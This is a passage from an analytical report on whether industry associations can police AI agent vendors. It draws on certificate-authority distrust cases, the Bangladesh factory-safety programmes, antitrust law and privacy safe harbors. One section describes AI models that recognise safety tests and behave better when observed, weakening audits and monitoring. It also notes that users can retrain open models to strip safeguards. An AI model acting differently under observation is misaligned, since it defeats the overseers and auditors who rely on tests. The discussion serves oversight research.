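In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance agreed to show AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, which business customers use to check the security of cloud and AI companies. A company already in the registry, such as Ada, which sells customer-service agents, can add AIUC-1's mark to its entry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, the certificate covers a specific AI system or product, so a buyer should check that it covers the agent on offer and not another from the same vendor.

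The registry makes certificates easier to find, which could raise V, the value of membership in the earlier model, if large customers begin to insist on them. Some vendors apparently think the certificate helps them sell. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November BlackLine advertised itself as the first certified platform for agents that handle corporate finance. But the listing is not an independent check on the certificate, because the Alliance helped to develop the standard and its announcement mentions no further tests of its own.

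The announcement also contains no evidence that certified agents cause fewer incidents. Such evidence would be hard to produce without compulsory reporting like that used in the chemical studies. An insurer's claims would show how often its own customers' agents caused expensive damage, but not how often other agents did. Even with records from both groups, self-selection could make certified agents look safer whether or not the audits had helped.

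A fairer test would follow the same agents before and after certification and compare them with similar agents whose vendors had applied but were still waiting. Until someone does this, buyers can reasonably treat a certificate as a sign that a vendor has let outsiders test its product, but they have much less reason to treat it as a measure of how often the product fails.

### When a model recognises a test

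Plant operators in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming, under both the old system and the new one. They could run their pollution filters that day and switch them off afterwards. An AI agent could also behave better during a test than afterwards, without its vendor's help, if the underlying model detected the test.

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines advanced models before their release, indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

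According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic noticed in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than its earlier models at recognising tests. Its researchers decided that the model wasn't being malicious when it behaved better under observation. They may be right, but an auditor has to know how an agent will behave when it doesn't think anyone is watching, whatever its motives.

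A model that recognises tests does not necessarily misbehave or act differently in real use. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than concluding that it is one. The most important figure is how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If it had that suspicion in 90 percent of tests and 90 percent of real tasks, the suspicion would not help it tell the two apart, and a model that behaved well whenever it was suspicious would behave well at least 90 percent of the time. If the figure for real tasks were 5 percent, the tests would reveal very little about the other 95 percent.

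Researchers can directly measure whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did so in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where they also gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. An agent auditor could report whether an agent can recognise tests alongside its test results, so that buyers would know how much to rely on them. But the problem may well get worse. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

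Test recognition is most serious when the auditor wants to know what a model would choose to do, and least serious when the vendor has removed the choice. If the shop's payment system rejects every refund above $50, an auditor can check this by sending it a request for $51, without involving the model. Records of real work are also useful because the agent produced them while serving customers, not while taking a test. They could show that an agent skipped approval in one real purchase out of twenty even though it always asked for approval in the tests, which more tests might never have revealed.

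## Can an association punish its own members?

When an auditor finds that a member's agent ignores its spending limit, the association has to decide how to respond to a company that helps pay the association's staff. The table ranks the possible responses from mildest to harshest.

| Sanction | What makes it hurt | Why an association hesitates |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Managers care what their peers think, or expect worse to follow | It hesitates least here, because a warning costs almost nothing |
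| Publication | Customers, insurers and journalists can act on the news | Bad news about one member embarrasses the others and helps anyone suing |
| Fine | The member loses money | The member can refuse to pay and resign |
| Expulsion | The member loses whatever membership was worth | The association loses the member's dues and its right to inspect |
| Loss of market access | The member can't reach its customers | The association rarely controls access, and a joint refusal to deal may be illegal |

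The order is approximate. A large vendor might rather pay a $50,000 fine than have its customers read that its agent leaked their data.

Mild penalties work better when harsher ones can follow. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2020) cites a study of factories that supply the clothing company Gap, in which a failing audit grade improved a factory's conduct only if the factory also stood to lose orders. FINRA can collect fines partly because a brokerage needs its membership to stay in business, but companies don't need to belong to a voluntary association to stay in business.

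Expulsion can hurt the association as much as the member. Suppose dues depend on revenue and one vendor pays 30 percent of the budget. If the association expels that vendor, it may have to lay off the people who found the breach. The vendor can keep selling the same agent, and the association can no longer inspect it or make the vendor report incidents. The association may reasonably conclude that a bad member does less harm inside than outside. But members who know it thinks this way have little reason to fear expulsion. Responsible Care's early members had seen nobody expelled.

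Loss of market access avoids some of these problems if someone other than the association imposes it. Web browser makers have imposed this penalty several times.

### How Symantec lost its certificate business

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs to check that the site belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a file that ties its web address to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, and it shows visitors a warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else.

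Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any address. A criminal who got a false certificate for the bank and could redirect its visitors could pose as the bank, even if the bank had never dealt with the authority that wrongly issued it.

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules through the CA/Browser Forum. A new rule needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the authorities that take part and more than half of the companies whose software uses certificates. But the group can't punish anyone who breaks the rules. Its bylaws (2023) state that it has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others".

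Public logs make breaches much easier to find. The digital rights group EFF explains that participating authorities submit each certificate to at least two logs, and that outsiders can add certificates they find. Website owners can then get an alert when a new certificate for their address appears. From January 2015, Google's Chrome browser required authorities to log "extended validation" certificates, which involve extra checks on the applicant.

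In September 2015 these logs showed that an authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com. Google had neither requested nor authorised it, according to *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). The certificate came from an internal test and was valid for one day, and EFF saw no sign of malice.

Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google (2015) found several more after a few minutes of checking the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, along with 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Its first investigation had missed most of the improper certificates, though there is less reason than in Gujarat to think anyone lied.

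Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. The following January, Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate-management company, found 108 more bad ones, according to TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces the case Google's engineers then made against the company. The engineers said that an initial list of 127 suspect certificates had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years, though Symantec disputed the larger figure. They also said Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision.

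Symantec's size gave it some protection. As of January 2015, it had issued more than 30 percent of all valid certificates. If Chrome had rejected them all at once, a large part of the web would have stopped working normally, and site owners who had done nothing wrong would have had to find another supplier quickly. Google's engineers also worried that people who saw too many browser warnings would learn to ignore them.

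Google therefore phased in the penalty. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, 21 months after Ayer's discovery. By then Symantec no longer owned the business. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) records that Symantec chose to sell it to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of building a new system that browsers would trust.

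### Entrust

Entrust, another authority, got into trouble in 2024 over a much smaller fault. About 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. Entrust argued that the omission had no effect on security, which may well be true. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates and proposed making the link optional. After criticism, it agreed to withdraw them. The rules gave it five days, but by 1 May it had withdrawn only 55 percent.

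Browser makers objected less to the missing link than to Entrust's habit of treating deadlines as optional. Entrust had made similar mistakes in 2020 and promised to improve. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked for a new plan. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) described the promises in that plan as "not meaningfully different" from the ones Entrust had already broken. In the earlier cases, Entrust had also said that some customers were resisting quick replacement of their certificates. An authority that depends on its customers' fees has a reason to give them more time than the rules allow.

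In June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates by default from November. Mozilla followed with a cut-off at the end of November. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, and Chrome could tell them from new ones by their timestamps in the logs. This let Google cut off Entrust's future sales without immediately breaking its customers' websites, and a penalty is easier to use when it does little harm to bystanders.

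In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Todd Wilkinson (2024) of Entrust wrote that the company was disappointed and committed to improvement. Entrust arranged to vet customers for another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any mistakes. In January 2025, Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo. Chrome has since acted against two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025).

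Forum membership is probably not worth much on its own (a low V in the earlier model), but that did not matter because the penalty was losing nearly every potential customer. Browser makers also do not depend on dues from certificate authorities. They do have other interests, though. Google issues certificates itself, so it was punishing competitors. The public logs and incident reports helped others check whether Google was being fair, and Mozilla reached the same conclusion about both companies.

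These cases show that even a very large supplier can lose its business for breaking industry rules if someone else controls access to its customers, but they don't measure how much safer the web became. An AI agent is harder to judge than a certificate, because an agent that overspends once in a thousand purchases may look normal, while anyone who opens a faulty certificate can see that the link is missing.

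### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed on the garment workers inside. Boudreau reports that this and other accidents at exporting factories in 2012 and 2013 killed at least 1,273 people. Within weeks of the collapse, mostly European clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

The Accord was a legally binding contract. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) describes a steering committee with three union seats, three company seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. About $11 million a year paid for inspections and training, and the Accord employed 94 engineers. It published each factory's faults, repair deadlines and progress, and the names of factories it had cut off. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying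 from it.

By March 2018 engineers had found 131,953 hazards at 1,621 factories. The factories had fixed about 83 percent of them, including some repairs that engineers had yet to check. The rate was 87 percent for electrical faults, 81 percent for fire hazards and 71 percent for structural problems, which can be much more expensive to fix. Engineers had recommended temporarily evacuating 50 buildings at severe risk of collapse. The Accord had cut off 96 factories.

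Progress was substantial but slow. Most factories with repairs still to make had missed their original deadlines, and 823 factories still lacked adequate fire alarms. The Accord could have cut off every late factory, but over a thousand were late, and closing them would have put many people out of work. As with Google and Symantec, the penalty was too destructive to use on everyone who deserved it.

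The factories were suppliers, not members, so the Accord lost no dues by cutting them off. The brands that funded it are the better test. In 2016 two global union federations took two brands to arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had failed to make their suppliers repair buildings on time and had not paid enough to make the repairs affordable. The tribunal agreed to hear the claims. One brand settled in December 2017, and the other agreed to pay $2.3 million the following month.

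The unions, rather than the other brands, brought these cases. The unions had less to lose from a quarrel because they did not share a market or a lobbyist with the accused brands. Their right to sue came from the contract, so the brands could not withdraw it when it became inconvenient. An association made up only of competing companies would have no comparable party to bring cases.

### The company-run Alliance

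Several American retailers refused to join the Accord because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration, according to Boudreau. North American companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety and ran it themselves. If a factory failed to comply, all 29 members stopped buying from it. On paper, the Alliance's final results, reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018), were at least as good as the Accord's.

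| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions | Companies |
| Date of figures | March 2018 | December 2018 |
| Factories covered | 1,621 | 600 to 700 |
| Hazards fixed | 83% | 93% |
| Factories cut off | 96 | 178 |

The repair rates are not directly comparable. The Alliance had nine more months, and the Accord's figure includes more than 45,000 faults that engineers found on later visits. Cutting off bad factories can also raise the overall rate. Suppose ten factories have 100 faults each, nine fix 90 of them and one fixes 20. The overall rate is 83 percent, but it rises to 90 percent if the worst factory drops out of the count. The Alliance cut off a much larger share of its suppliers, so this could explain part of its lead.

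Even so, the Alliance seems to have completed more of its work. It reported that 428 factories had finished all their repairs. In an earlier count of about 1,600 Accord factories, only 127 had finished the repairs from their first inspections, according to The Daily Star's *82pc remediation complete*. This counts against the view that only unions and arbitration can make such a system work. The Alliance's members were willing to punish factories that depended on their orders, but the comparison can't show whether they would have punished one another.

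Boudreau ran a randomised trial with the Alliance, which helped fund it. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but the committees were mostly inactive. The Alliance began enforcing the law at 41 randomly chosen factories, and at another 43 about 11 months later. Six months of reports, calls and visits raised compliance by 0.20 standard deviations and a measure of safety by 0.14. At the 62 factories with medical records, the share of workers seeking treatment fell by about 15 percent.

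Well-managed factories produced most of the improvement. Badly managed ones did not improve significantly, and their workers became less satisfied, possibly because the committees had raised their hopes. A penalty gives a firm a reason to comply but doesn't teach it how, so an association of agent vendors may have to help its weaker members as well as threaten them with penalties.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. The Accord's successor is still running, and its signatories renewed their commitments in Bangladesh in 2023, according to the International Accord. Since January 2026 the inspectors have published quarterly figures on the repairs most likely to save lives (International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*).

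### When a penalty becomes an illegal boycott

If an association of agent vendors tried to keep an unsafe vendor out of the market, the vendor could sue. Rivals who agree not to deal with a firm, or who persuade its customers or suppliers not to, may be running an illegal group boycott. The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a firm harmed by such an agreement can recover three times its proven losses. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

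A safety motive is not enough to protect an association from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Four other Supreme Court cases help show when exclusion is easier to defend.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone and teleprinter lines to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas who was not a member. It gave him no warning and refused to tell him why. Federal law let the exchange police its members, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse a boycott imposed without notice or a hearing. Without either, nobody could check whether the exchange had a good reason.

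*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave associations more freedom to expel members. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them, also without a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal unless the shop showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. It also explained that *Silver* was based on the special powers of stock exchanges. The legality of an expulsion does not depend on whether the member got a hearing.

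*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned who writes an association's rules. The National Fire Protection Association was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. Many governments adopt the code as law, so Allied Tube argued that it had been legally petitioning those governments. The Court rejected that argument, reasoning that private standards can be good for competition only if the process keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

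*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state licensing board made up mostly of practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering tooth whitening, which dentists also sold. It claimed the state's immunity from competition law. The Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active competitors gets immunity only if the state actively supervises it, meaning that an official who isn't in the business can review and overturn its decisions. An AI body that a state endorsed but did not supervise could not count on immunity.

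An agent association would have a much stronger defence if it punished breaches of a precise, published rule. Suppose its code forbids agents to exceed a customer's spending limit without approval, and an auditor records twelve purchases that broke this rule. The association sends the vendor the evidence and gives it time to reply. People who don't work for the vendor's competitors hold a hearing and give written reasons for their decision, and different people hear any appeal. The vendor can return once it fixes the fault. If three competitors met in private and expelled the vendor because its agent was not "responsibly designed", a court would have good reason to suspect that they wanted to take its customers.

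Good procedure only partly solves the problem, because the most effective penalties also carry the most legal risk. *Northwest Wholesale* protects an association whose members can compete without belonging to it. If large customers bought agents only from members, an expelled vendor could argue that the association controlled something the vendor needed to compete. A weak association can expel almost any member with little legal risk, but few vendors would mind being expelled from it.

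The browser makers were in an easier legal position because each made its own decision. American law gives a company a lot of freedom to choose whom it deals with, though less if it dominates its market. Google and Mozilla chose different cut-off dates for Entrust, but in Symantec's case they discussed the dates in public and tried to agree on them, which comes closer to acting jointly. The Forum tries to avoid legal trouble by opening its face-to-face meetings with a warning not to discuss prices, costs, customers or planned services. An agent association could publish its audit results and leave each customer to decide for itself what to buy.

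The Accord required joint action, since every brand had to drop an unsafe factory. But the brands bought from the factories rather than competing with them, so they had little to gain from driving one out of business. Agent vendors, by contrast, might well pick up the customers of a rival they expelled.

### European law and official guidance

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. A restriction can still be legal, but only if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves real competition in the market. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

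The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a technical standard will normally be acceptable if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, everyone has fair access to the standard and nobody has to follow it. An association that punishes members for ignoring its standard would fail the last condition. It could still be acting legally, but it would have to justify the restriction in other ways. The guidelines are less strict on sustainability standards, which can bind companies that choose to join.

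In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the International Skating Union, which could ban skaters for life if they entered competitions it hadn't approved. The union also organised competitions, so it was deciding whether its rivals could operate. A body with that power needs clear, objective and proportionate rules, and courts must be able to review its decisions properly. The founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be in a similar position if the body could decide whether their competitors' models were fit to sell.

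In the United States, companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In a 2014 statement, the two agencies had said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. Neither document was written with AI safety in mind, but by analogy with the 2014 statement, a warning that hidden text on a certain kind of web page can hijack agents should be fairly safe to share. A group of companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan.

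The legal risk depends a lot on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a test is fairly safe, but requiring members to pass it is riskier. The New York State Assembly urged AI laboratories to agree on how fast they work, and such an agreement would probably be riskier still. Courts are suspicious when competitors agree to produce less, and a joint delay in releasing models could look like that kind of agreement.

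### Who can afford to join

An association that never expels anyone can still keep competitors out by making membership expensive. If members need an audit that costs $200,000 a year, a vendor with $1 billion in sales spends 0.02 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $1 million in sales spends 20 percent. Established vendors might therefore support a costly rule even if it does little for safety.

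Bangladesh provides some evidence that safety programmes can be hard on smaller or poorer firms. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the reaction to the Rana Plaza disaster left the country's garment industry with 33.3 percent fewer factories by 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. Factory managers told researchers writing for an LSE blog that they had received no loans or other help with repairs, although the Accord's brands had promised to make sure the money was available. Brands were also paying less for clothes while asking for safer factories. Anner found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers exported to the United States fell by 13 percent after the disaster.

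The estimate of lost factories probably overstates the harm done by the safety programmes. Around the same time, Bangladesh raised its minimum wage by 77 percent, at the end of 2013, and Western governments withdrew some trade benefits. Some of the factories that closed may have been too dangerous to keep open. Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury (2025), in *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance*, surveyed 322 firms and found that complying with the two programmes raised labour productivity but had no significant effect on profits or access to markets. The survey could not include firms that had already closed, so its results may look better than the average firm's experience.

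A common standard can also help small firms. A bank may trust an agent from Microsoft because it knows the company, but it has no easy way to judge one from a start-up. A respected certificate would give the start-up evidence to show the bank. It could also replace the separate security reviews that large customers might otherwise demand. If ten customers each asked for a $40,000 review, a single $200,000 audit would save the start-up half the money. This works only if customers accept the certificate in place of their own reviews.

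Agent vendors' costs may differ greatly from those of clothing factories. A factory owner has to buy fire doors for every building, while a vendor can sometimes fix every copy of its agent with one update. Costs also depend on the rule. A small vendor can block large unapproved payments fairly cheaply but may struggle to run a permanent team that attacks its own product. The charge that safety rules protect incumbents is most convincing when a rule requires a large staff or a lot of paperwork and nobody can show that it prevents accidents.

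### Vendors and users outside the association

An association gets its authority from its members' consent, so it has none over a vendor that never joined. It can't make that vendor hand over records or pay a fine, which gives the vendors with the most to hide the strongest reason not to join.

Browser makers could reach every certificate authority, including those outside the Forum, because every authority needed browsers to accept its certificates. Clothing brands had less reach. According to a report from NYU, the Accord and the Alliance covered about 2,300 active factories, and the government oversaw about 1,650 more. Many other factories, mostly doing subcontracted work, fell outside all three and might make clothes for export without ever being inspected.

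Openly released models are even harder to reach. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and build an agent. There may be no vendor to expel, and a supplier can't cut off access to a model that is already on the user's computer. Even a developer that belongs to the association and tested the model carefully can't recall the copies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor and control AI models in use. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but they are less effective when people run models on their own machines. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its built-in safeguards.

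An association might still influence some of these users through the services their agents need. A bank could refuse payments from uncertified agents, and a shop could block them from its website, provided that each made its own decision and could recognise such agents. Someone who runs an agent at home to order groceries might then choose a certified one, but a person using an agent to write fraudulent emails could easily do without a certificate, because that doesn't require permission from the bank or the shop.

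## How much depends on the threat of law?

A law can bind vendors that never join an association, and even the prospect of a law can change what vendors do. People disagree about how immediate the threat has to be. Supporters of self-policing think a distant threat is enough, because an industry that wants to stay unregulated has to keep its critics fairly content. Opponents reply that firms write codes to make the threat go away, and can relax once it has. Supporters of public oversight want a power that already exists, like the SEC's power over FINRA, so that misbehavior can be addressed without building support for a new law each time.

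Past cases are mixed on whether industry norms need the threat of law. American game shops kept refusing to sell violent games to children after the Supreme Court had made a law against such sales unlikely. But Philadelphia Electric's executives left only after the nuclear regulator had shut down their plant.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms respond to a possible law. In the model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers who care about pollution then decide whether to organise and campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, consumers and firms both lobby, and the outcome depends on how much effort each puts in.

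Firms can anticipate the campaign before they decide how much to do. In a simplified version, let G be what a law would be worth to the public, K what it would cost to campaign for one, and b what the firms' voluntary measures are worth. A campaign is worthwhile only if

G − b > K

Firms that want to prevent a campaign therefore set b at G − K, the lowest level that prevents one, because going higher would waste money.

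Suppose a law on AI agents would be worth $10 million to the public, but campaigning for it would cost the public $4 million. The public would be left with a gain of $6 million, so vendors can prevent the campaign by offering safety worth $6 million, which leaves the public no worse off. If that safety costs vendors $4 million, while the law would cost them $8 million to obey and $2 million to fight, they save $6 million. The table shows how the vendors' offer changes with the cost of campaigning, using invented figures in millions of dollars.

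| Cost of campaigning (K) | Voluntary safety needed to prevent a campaign (b) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 |

A distant threat of law can work, but only if campaigners could afford to carry it out. Vendors can ignore the threat if a campaign would cost more than the law is worth to the campaigners. If campaigning is very cheap, vendors have to offer almost everything the law would require to prevent a campaign, and some may prefer to take their chances with the legislature.

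Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett give conditions under which voluntary action leaves both firms and campaigners better off, once the cost of the political fight is included. They reason that campaigners will reject any offer that is worse for them than fighting. Both sides also avoid spending money on lobbying against each other.

That reasoning is less reassuring if campaigners can't tell what the firms are doing. If vendors claim to offer safety worth $6 million but deliver $2 million, campaigners may not act, and the public loses $4 million. Campaigners may also care about different harms than the victims do. Users of AI agents might settle for protection of their own bank accounts, which doesn't help a stranger whose website the agents overload.

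A code can also make a law harder to pass, such as by persuading legislators that the industry has already solved the problem. In the example, if the code raises the cost of campaigning for the law from $4 million to $8 million, vendors need to offer only $2 million of safety instead of $6 million. Critics fear this most, and it can happen without the firms lying.

Safety measures that agent vendors adopt to prevent a law may also disappear once the threat has passed, because a vendor can remove a confirmation step with one update. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment for the same reason will probably keep using it.

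To test the model, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett compared toxic releases across American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They used membership of conservation groups as a sign of how easily people in a state could organise. Releases fell faster where membership was higher, as the model predicts.

The comparison does not isolate the threat of law, because conservation groups can also sue companies, complain to newspapers and persuade people to buy from someone else. It does not show that the public did better than it would have under a law, and it is not evidence in favour of an association. Members of Responsible Care faced similar pressure in roughly the same years but cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies. The pressure may have worked on individual firms without the code adding anything.

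An association could still help in an industry with many firms by dividing up the work and punishing free riders, but only if it has penalties that firms care about.

### Plants that promised to police themselves

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived some penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. A company that uses the policy promises to police itself, but it can make that promise without changing much.

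Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which companies followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They looked at whether plants that had made such a commitment later improved their compliance, and at how regulators had treated the plants and their competitors.

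Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were much less likely to follow through.

The first two findings are compatible, even though inspectors are also a kind of threat. Regular inspections give a plant a continuing reason to do the work, whereas a threat of punishment unless it signs up mainly gives it a reason to sign. Short and Toffel think that explicit threats can weaken managers' own sense that they ought to comply. Or the plants that signed up only under threat may have been less willing from the start. The study can't fully separate these two explanations, because nobody assigned the threats or the inspections at random.

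An earlier paper by the same two researchers found that plants which committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then watched those plants less, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). The evidence was strong only for plants with clean records. If close surveillance makes self-policing work, regulators may undermine it by watching plants less in return for a promise. Relaxing inspections of plants that have behaved well for years could still be sensible, since it frees inspectors to visit the others.

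The findings suggest that a distant threat of law isn't enough, at least for the worst firms. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations. In AI, the White House accord of September 2026 was made under heavy political pressure and without regular government inspection. Plants kept their promises under roughly the opposite conditions. But chemical plants in the 1990s already had to obey detailed legal limits, and most AI agents don't, so the comparison is loose.

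### When a broken promise is deception

American law already gives some voluntary promises legal force. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, so the FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about something that matters to their choice. If a vendor advertises that its agent never spends money without asking, but knows that the agent often does, the FTC can bring a case without an AI-specific law. Most states have similar laws against deceptive practices.

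The law against deceptive claims covers agent vendors as well as frontier developers. HubSpot would be as exposed as OpenAI if it publicly claimed to follow an association's code and didn't. But the offence would be the false claim rather than the breach, so a member that never mentioned the code to its customers could break it without deceiving anyone, unless it had made the same promise elsewhere.

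The FTC used this power in 2020 against Miniclip, an online game maker. The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), an industry body, had ended Miniclip's membership of its children's privacy programme in 2015, but Miniclip kept claiming to be a member for about four years. IAPP's *Oversight, transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated* reports that Angela Campbell, a law professor, called the FTC's response "very troubling". The response had taken years, dealt only with the false claim of membership, and punished no underlying privacy violations. CARU said it would now routinely check whether companies it had removed were still using its name.

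Deception law can also apply to the body that issues the badge. In 2014 the FTC accused the privacy certifier TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An association that advertises regular audits could face a similar case if it doesn't carry them out.

The FTC often responds to a first deception with just an order to stop. Breaking that order can cost far more. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order. It is also much easier for the FTC to prove that "never spends without asking" is false than to prove that a company was not "committed to responsible AI", so a vendor's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague promises.

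### Approved programmes for children's privacy

The legal link is stronger in children's privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's permission before they knowingly collect personal information from children under 13. It also lets industry groups and companies run "safe harbor" programmes. The FTC must approve a programme's rules, which have to protect children at least as well as the government's own. A company that follows an approved programme's rules counts as complying with the law.

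MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* describes the benefit of joining a safe harbor program as heightened protection from FTC prosecution. Companies must follow the privacy rules whether they join, stay out or leave, and membership only changes who checks their compliance first.

The FTC still has to make sure that the programmes do their job, and it has seldom punished one that didn't. In 2021 it removed Aristotle International, which had run an approved programme since 2012, for not monitoring its members properly. Aristotle's programme was one of seven and, according to the FTC, the first to be removed in the two decades since the privacy rule took effect. Aristotle had already left by then, since Millar and Marshall (2021) report that FTC staff warned it earlier that year, that it said on 1 June it was quitting, and that the FTC announced the removal on 4 August.

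Aristotle denied intentionally ignoring the rules and said that FTC staff had never suggested it had. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, was more concerned that websites and app developers fund the bodies that police them, which he saw as a "clear conflict of interest".

One removal in 20 years may mean that the FTC found little wrong with the other six programmes, or that it didn't look very hard. Outsiders had trouble judging, because programmes did not have to publish a list of their members. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), an update to the privacy rule, changed what programmes must assess. It also requires them to publish their membership lists and give the FTC more information.

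*Foghorn Whistle Blows*, a guide by the programme operator BBB National Programs, explains how the FTC oversees programmes. A programme's report must describe any disciplinary action against a member. The programme must also keep its records for at least three years and, if the FTC asks, hand over consumer complaints, disciplinary records and assessment results. The FTC must approve any change to the programme's rules.

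These duties make it easier to notice when a programme does nothing. The new lists also let a parent or journalist check a company's claim to be a member, which could have exposed Miniclip much sooner. According to the law firm Davis Polk, companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amended rule, and the safe harbour programmes had earlier deadlines. It's therefore too soon to know how much the changes have helped.

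COPPA would punish an AI agent vendor only for mishandling children's data. No American law yet gives similar status to a general code for agents.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union has come closest to combining an AI code with a standing legal power. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act states many of these duties broadly, so the European Commission had independent experts lead the writing of a code of practice that explains how to meet them.

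The code appeared in July 2025 after nine months of work by more than a thousand participants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the Act gave model providers a leading role in the process. Near the end, critics complained that several large American companies had privileged access and too much influence over the text. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

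In August, Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later listed 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The lower number doesn't prove that companies quit, because the list can lag behind new signatures and companies can merge. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

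The list also includes ServiceNow and WRITER, which sell agents to businesses, but not Salesforce or HubSpot. Only current or future providers of general-purpose models can sign the code, so it wasn't written for vendors like HubSpot.

Signing changes how the Commission checks a company but not whether the law applies to it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the difference.

| | Companies that sign | Companies that don't |
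|---|---|---|
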